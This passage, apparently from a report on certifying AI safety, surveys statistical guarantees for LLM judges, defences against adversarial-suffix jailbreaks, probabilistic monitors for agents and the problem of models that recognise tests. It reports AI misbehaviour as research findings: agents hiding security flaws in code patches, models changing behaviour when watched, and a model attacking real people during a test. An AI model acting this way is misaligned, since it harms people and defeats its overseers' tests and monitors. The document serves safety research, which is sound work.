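In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify a judge's overall error rate. PAC-Bayes theory limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. The limit is tighter when what the model learned can be described in fewer bits. Lamb and colleagues start with an existing safety judge and make a very small adjustment to it. For one version of Llama Guard 3, the adjustment takes only 80 bits to describe. They can then use the same labelled examples for training and certification.

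On BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 labelled prompt-response pairs, the five judges had certified error rates of 16.9% to 22.6%, with 95% confidence. With this many examples, an 80-bit description adds only about one percentage point to the certified rate, so most of it must come from errors the judges actually make. A standard adjustment took 0.8 to 28 million bits to describe, and its certified error rate was 100%, which guarantees nothing.

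Overall error rate is a poor guide to how many harmful responses a judge misses. If half the labelled pairs were harmful, the judge could have missed up to 34% of the harmful ones with an overall error rate of 16.9%. In live use, where perhaps 1 response in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that labelled every response safe would have an error rate of 0.1% and miss every harmful response.

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) certifies a limit on the miss rate, the share of malicious requests that a judge fails to block. The judge is a general-purpose language model whose system prompt specifies which requests to block. The simpler of the paper's two procedures generates a pool of system prompts and tests each one on held-out malicious requests. It keeps the prompts whose miss rate is certifiably below a chosen limit, then picks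 the one that lets through the most harmless requests.

Certifying a system prompt for a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes 104 malicious requests if there are ten candidates, the Bonferroni correction is used, and the prompt blocks every request. The other procedure rewrites system prompts based on their test results, and restricts what information the search gets from the reserved data to keep the guarantee valid. On four datasets of attacks and information leaks, the selected prompts stayed within the chosen limit. The pharmacy could certify a judge of its answers in the same way, using harmful answers instead of malicious requests.

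Suitable examples for testing the judge may be hard to find. If 3,000 of the model's answers contain no harm, they can't show how often the judge misses harmful ones. Staff could write harmful answers themselves, but these may be more blatant than the model's real mistakes, which would make the judge look better than it is. An altered model like the one Angell and colleagues use could supply more realistic examples, though people would still have to label them.

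### Which harms suit an average rate

An average rate works well for harms where the total damage depends on the number of cases and no single case outweighs the rest. If a chatbot uses toxic wording in 1 response in 10,000, for example, halving that rate roughly halves the damage. Bulk privacy leaks, such as stray email addresses, are similar. At a large company's scale, these harms are also common enough for staff to check the rate on live responses.

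The average is much less suitable when a single response can cause most of the harm. If one response gives someone workable instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, the other 999,999 harmless responses do little to offset it. A single privacy leak can also cause most of the harm, yet revealing the address of someone hiding from a violent partner counts as one leak, the same as revealing a stray email address.

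The chain could give severe cases a larger loss, but this requires more data. Suppose it scores a minor fault as 1 and a potentially fatal dose as 10,000, and wants to keep the average loss at or below 0.1. With a maximum loss of 10,000, conformal risk control needs at least 99,999 calibration answers even if none of them contains a fault.

For doses, a better option than a statistical limit is a program that compares every dose in an answer with the maximum in the leaflet and blocks answers containing any dose that is too high. Advice to stop taking a heart medicine is harder for a program to judge, so the pharmacy chain should send a pharmacist every answer that recommends stopping or changing a prescribed medicine.

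## Guarantees for agents, hostile users and models that recognise tests

The harm limits described so far apply to one fixed distribution of prompts, with a single response to each. Hostile users search for prompts that produce harmful responses, so their prompts follow a different distribution. An agent's actions change the situations it faces next. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. In all these cases the test data differ systematically from the live data, so a larger or fresher sample doesn't remove the difference.

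### Limiting what an attacker can change

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the pharmacy's past prompts produced a harmful answer. A hostile user who finds one of those prompts can send it repeatedly and post it online for others to copy. The rate of harmful answers among those users may be close to 100%, which can't be predicted from the average over past prompts. A certificate that covers only a restricted kind of attack can still be useful.

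SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues published in 2023, defends against attacks that add a string of characters to a harmful request. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and sends every copy to the model. An automatic judge labels the responses, and the system returns one that agrees with the majority. The original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least k of its added characters have changed.

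Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption on two open models with 7 billion parameters, using 500 malicious prompts. The success rate of the attacks fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it didn't drop to zero. They therefore assume only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k or more changes. Each altered copy then stops the attack with probability at least

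(1 − ε) × P(at least k of the altered characters fall in the added text).

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, a prompt has 240 characters, including 100 added by the attacker, and the defence alters 24. On average, ten of the altered characters fall in the added text, and at least six do so 97.8% of the time. For one type of attack on Llama 2, their measurements support k = 6 and ε = 0.05, so each copy stops the attack at least 92.9% of the time. If the copies fail independently, a majority vote among three succeeds 98.6% of the time. With the ten copies they suggest, it succeeds more than 99.99% of the time, well above their target of 95%.

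That last figure is probably too good. The certificate holds only if every attack is fragile, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from an average over many attacks. If 5% of attacks survived any alteration and the rest never survived six changes, the average would also give ε = 0.05. Voting would then be useless against that 5%, however many copies the system made. Their fitted curve levels off at a success rate of 1.3%, which may mean a few such attacks exist.

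The certificate also doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the random changes as they see the results. Nor does it cover requests that persuade the model through their meaning, without any fragile added text, or attacks spread over several turns. Altering a tenth of the characters could harm honest customers, for example by turning the name of one medicine into another.

### Certifying a written distribution of prompts

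Another way to restrict the claim is to write down exactly which prompts it covers. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this. A Lumos program describes a graph that links related items, which might be medicines, symptoms or whole questions. It draws random pieces of the graph and turns them into prompts. For a conversation, it might follow a random path through related questions and count the whole path as one sample.

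Because the program draws its samples independently from one distribution, ordinary binomial statistics apply. If 10 of 1,000 sampled conversations contain a harmful response, the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. This interval is valid for the distribution in the program, whatever real users do. The program is also a precise statement of the contract's assumption that an auditor can read and change as new threats appear.

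Chaudhary and colleagues found severe failures this way. Qwen-VL, which reads images and text, gave safe advice at most 10% of the time for right turns in rainy driving scenes. Qwen-3, with 4 billion parameters, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of hostile prompts. For the privacy test, the researchers randomly sampled prompts and used a program to bound the probability of a leak over all possible responses to each prompt.

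Such results are more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. A 24% leak rate on one realistic distribution is reason enough to keep the model away from private email. A 1% rate would not cover prompts the program can't generate, and it would still be an average. A user who already knew which prompts worked would need only one to get a harmful response, and even a user who drew 300 prompts at random from that distribution would have a 95% chance of getting at least one.

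### Estimating the chance of reaching an unsafe state

An agent can take several steps that each look harmless and together lead to harm. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Their monitor tries to predict the danger before it arrives:

1. Experts choose yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each possible combination of answers is a state.
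2. The system records past runs and counts how often each state follows each other state. It adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that a rare one doesn't get a probability of zero.
3. From these counts it computes, for each state, the probability that a run will never reach an unsafe state.
4. During use, the monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ. It either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

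The model in the third step is a *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Suppose the pharmacy lets an agent order repeat prescriptions, and the unsafe state is an order sent without an interaction check. From the state "order drafted, not checked", the agent runs the check 80% of the time, sends the order 5% of the time, and otherwise stays there. The chance that it eventually sends an unchecked order is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.80), or 5.9%. If the customer has just added a second medicine, the agent might run the check 60% of the time and send the order 20% of the time, which raises the chance to 25%. With θ = 0.9, the monitor would intervene only in the second case.

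Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on household tasks using a GPT-4o-mini agent. The last column assumes that no run both reached an unsafe state and completed its task. The figures for runs without a monitor are consistent with this assumption.

| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed the task | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 37.5% |
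| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87.0% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38.2% |

The strictest monitor prevented most of the harm by stopping 87% of runs. If it had stopped the same share at random, 5.3% of all runs would still have been unsafe and 7.7% would have completed the task, so its predictions helped only modestly. Warning the agent worked much better than stopping it, presumably because the agent could often correct its plan and continue.

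Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also applied the monitor to Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At the threshold that gave the longest average warning before a violation, 38.7 seconds, the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and the average warnings in seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds.

None of these monitors has a proven accuracy. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculate that estimating the probabilities for household tasks to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. More runs wouldn't help if the states left out something important. If the pharmacy's agent skips checks mainly when a customer is angry, and no state records the customer's mood, the monitor underestimates the risk with angry customers and overestimates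 it with calm ones. A hostile customer could also push the agent into behaviour that doesn't appear in the recorded runs.

### Adjusting an agent's caution after each action

Lekeufack and colleagues introduced *conformal decision theory* in 2024. It adjusts the agent's caution after every action, much as adaptive conformal inference adjusts a threshold after every answer, and it requires no model of how the agent behaves. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies it to agents.

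In their system, a capable agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. One of the options is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing. A group of weaker models, the overseers, scores every action. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for the default. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

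U − λΔ,

where λ sets how much the overseers' concern counts. After the action, someone observes the loss ℓ_t, a number between 0 and 1, and the system updates λ by the rule

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α).

Here α is the average loss the user will accept, and η is a step size. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.3, one flawed action raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 safe actions to reverse the increase.

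The guarantee depends on two conditions. The default must never cause a loss, and the overseers' scores must differ at least slightly between the default and every other action. There is then some value of λ, call it L, at or above which the system always chooses the default. Once λ reaches L, no loss can occur and λ starts to fall, so it can never rise above L + η. By the same reasoning as for adaptive conformal inference, after T actions

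average loss ≤ α + ((L − λ_0)/η + 1)/T,

where λ_0 is the starting value. With L = 1, λ_0 = 0 and η = 0.1, the last term is 11 percentage points after 100 actions and 1.1 after 1,000. Again the proof makes no assumption about where the situations come from, so it also covers agents that change their own surroundings.

#### Results on code and on games

Overman and Bayati's main experiment used 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the lowest-effort patch was the default. Half the time, the agent had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the highest-effort patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch in ten calls, each given only four random files from the project.

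The last column of the table, derived from the published rates, shows how many issues a system would solve with the same rate of hidden flaws if it ignored the overseers and chose at random between the default patch and the highest-effort patch.

| Rule | Patches with a hidden flaw | Issues solved | Solved by a random mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
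| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rate followed the target closely. It stayed within about two percentage points of the target even in a further test where the chance of secret instructions jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. But the overseers added very little, since the system solved only one to four more issues out of 300 than the random mix. When the overseers are poor judges, the method still controls the rate of harm, but mostly by giving up useful work.

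The other experiment used text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or betray to get ahead. Over 100 steps of one game, an unconstrained agent had an avoidable violation rate of 21.5%. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as the unconstrained one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game and, in separate calls, identified the violations, so an error in its judgement of right and wrong could affect both how it played and which violations it identified.

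#### Harm that someone sees and can bear

Overman and Bayati knew which patches had hidden flaws because they had planted them. In ordinary use, a flaw that looks like a reasonable design choice may go unnoticed for months. If reviewers notice only half the flawed patches, a controller that keeps the rate of noticed flaws at 5% leaves the true rate at about 10%. Delays in noticing flaws are less serious. If every loss is discovered within 50 actions, the limit on the average loss after 1,000 actions rises by five percentage points.

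The controller also has to incur losses to learn, because it loosens after every safe action and tightens only after a harmful one. It therefore tends to keep loosening until an action causes harm. This is a reasonable way to limit clumsy refunds or untidy code. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes, for which they recommend monitoring individual actions separately.

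There may be no default action that is safe in every situation. If an agent has cancelled a patient's old prescription but not yet ordered the new one, doing nothing is harmful.

### When a model recognises a test

The guarantees based on calibration assume that a model's responses to test prompts and live prompts are exchangeable. A model that recognises tests could break this assumption even if no human reader could tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

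When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This casts doubt on the exchangeability assumption, but it doesn't show that the model's suspicion changed its behaviour. If the model were equally suspicious in real use and reacted in the same way, the suspicion wouldn't break exchangeability.

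Other evidence comes closer to showing an effect on behaviour. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reported that AISI also found that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether they were monitored. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong forum post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. A judge model that examined the model's internal states classified 43% of the audit transcripts as showing a concrete choice shaped by awareness of a test. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model safer or less safe.

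A certificate can be much weaker if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model gives no harmful response to 3,000 test prompts, which would normally put an upper bound of 0.1% on its harm rate. If it suspected a test in 96% of them, only 120 responses show how it behaves when it doesn't. Those responses give an upper bound of about 2.5%, and only if their prompts resemble those in real use.

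Developers can try to make tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) built simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. They measured the model's tendency to sabotage safety research and its ability to distinguish the simulation from real use.

That ability is mathematically linked to the guarantee. Suppose a model causes harm in 10% of live sessions and in none of its tests. Given an equal mix of live and test sessions, an observer who guessed "live" after seeing harm and "test" otherwise would be right 55% of the time. Conversely, if nobody could do better than 55% from the model's behaviour, the frequency of any type of behaviour could differ by at most ten percentage points between tests and real use. In general, if the best possible accuracy is a, the difference is at most 2a − 1.

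This is much too weak for rare harms. To keep the difference below 1 in 100,000, the best accuracy could be at most 50.0005%. Asking the model to guess doesn't establish such a limit, because the model may be able to distinguish the two better than its answers show.

Bad test results remain informative. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who were not part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model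 appears to believe that nothing is real. A pharmacy choosing a model should therefore give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one.

### Bounds from samples or from a model of the world

Researchers disagree about what kind of guarantee could address these problems. Bensalem and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no guarantee where one is achievable, but call probabilistic contracts "the correct target" for a whole agent system. Their reasons are that a language model can respond to the same instruction with different plans, and that noisy sensors and changing conditions make an agent's surroundings uncertain.

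In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone can't provide enough assurance for powerful systems. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. A self-driving car might complete a million safe miles and then become less safe because other drivers have learned to drive aggressively around it. A deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The paper compares AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

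Their alternative has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be a bound on a probability, so both camps accept probabilities but disagree about whether the number should come mainly from samples of behaviour or from an explicit model.

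ProbGuard is a small example of the model-based approach, with a Markov chain as its world model. It shares the approach's main weakness, because a proof about the chain doesn't apply to the real agent if the chain is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every future effect that matters for the specification, which seems infeasible for an agent that talks to the public.

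They can reasonably reply that a model can be made pessimistic by allowing for more outcomes than can really happen. The task is also far easier when the agent can do very little. If the pharmacy's agent can only reorder items from a patient's existing prescriptions, a program can check each order against the permitted list. That check works regardless of who wrote the prompt or whether the model recognises a test.

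Supporters of probabilistic contracts can point out that many harms are easier to recognise than to define. A pharmacist can identify dangerous medical advice in an answer even though nobody has a precise definition of it, so a guarantee based on the pharmacist's labels can cover mistakes that nobody had listed. A contract also states the conditions under which its figure holds. If hostile users arrive or the model starts to recognise tests, the chain can see which assumption has failed, although it still needs a new guarantee.

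Neither approach covers a harm that nobody foresaw, that didn't occur in the samples and that the world model leaves out. Such harms are a realistic possibility. After its models were involved in several cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It then added tests for that behaviour, which help with later incidents of the same kind. The Institute for Security and Technology argues in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that testing before release is necessary but "cannot be the center of gravity for control". It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, preparing for incidents and periodically renewing permission to operate.

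Defenders of guarantees can answer that monitoring has the same limitation as Overman and Bayati's controller, because it usually finds an unforeseen harm only after the harm has begun. Restricting what an agent can do gives some protection in advance. An agent with no access to email can't leak records by email, even if nobody thought of that danger. Restrictions don't help with unforeseen effects of permitted actions, such as a correct repeat order for a medicine that the patient's doctor stopped yesterday.
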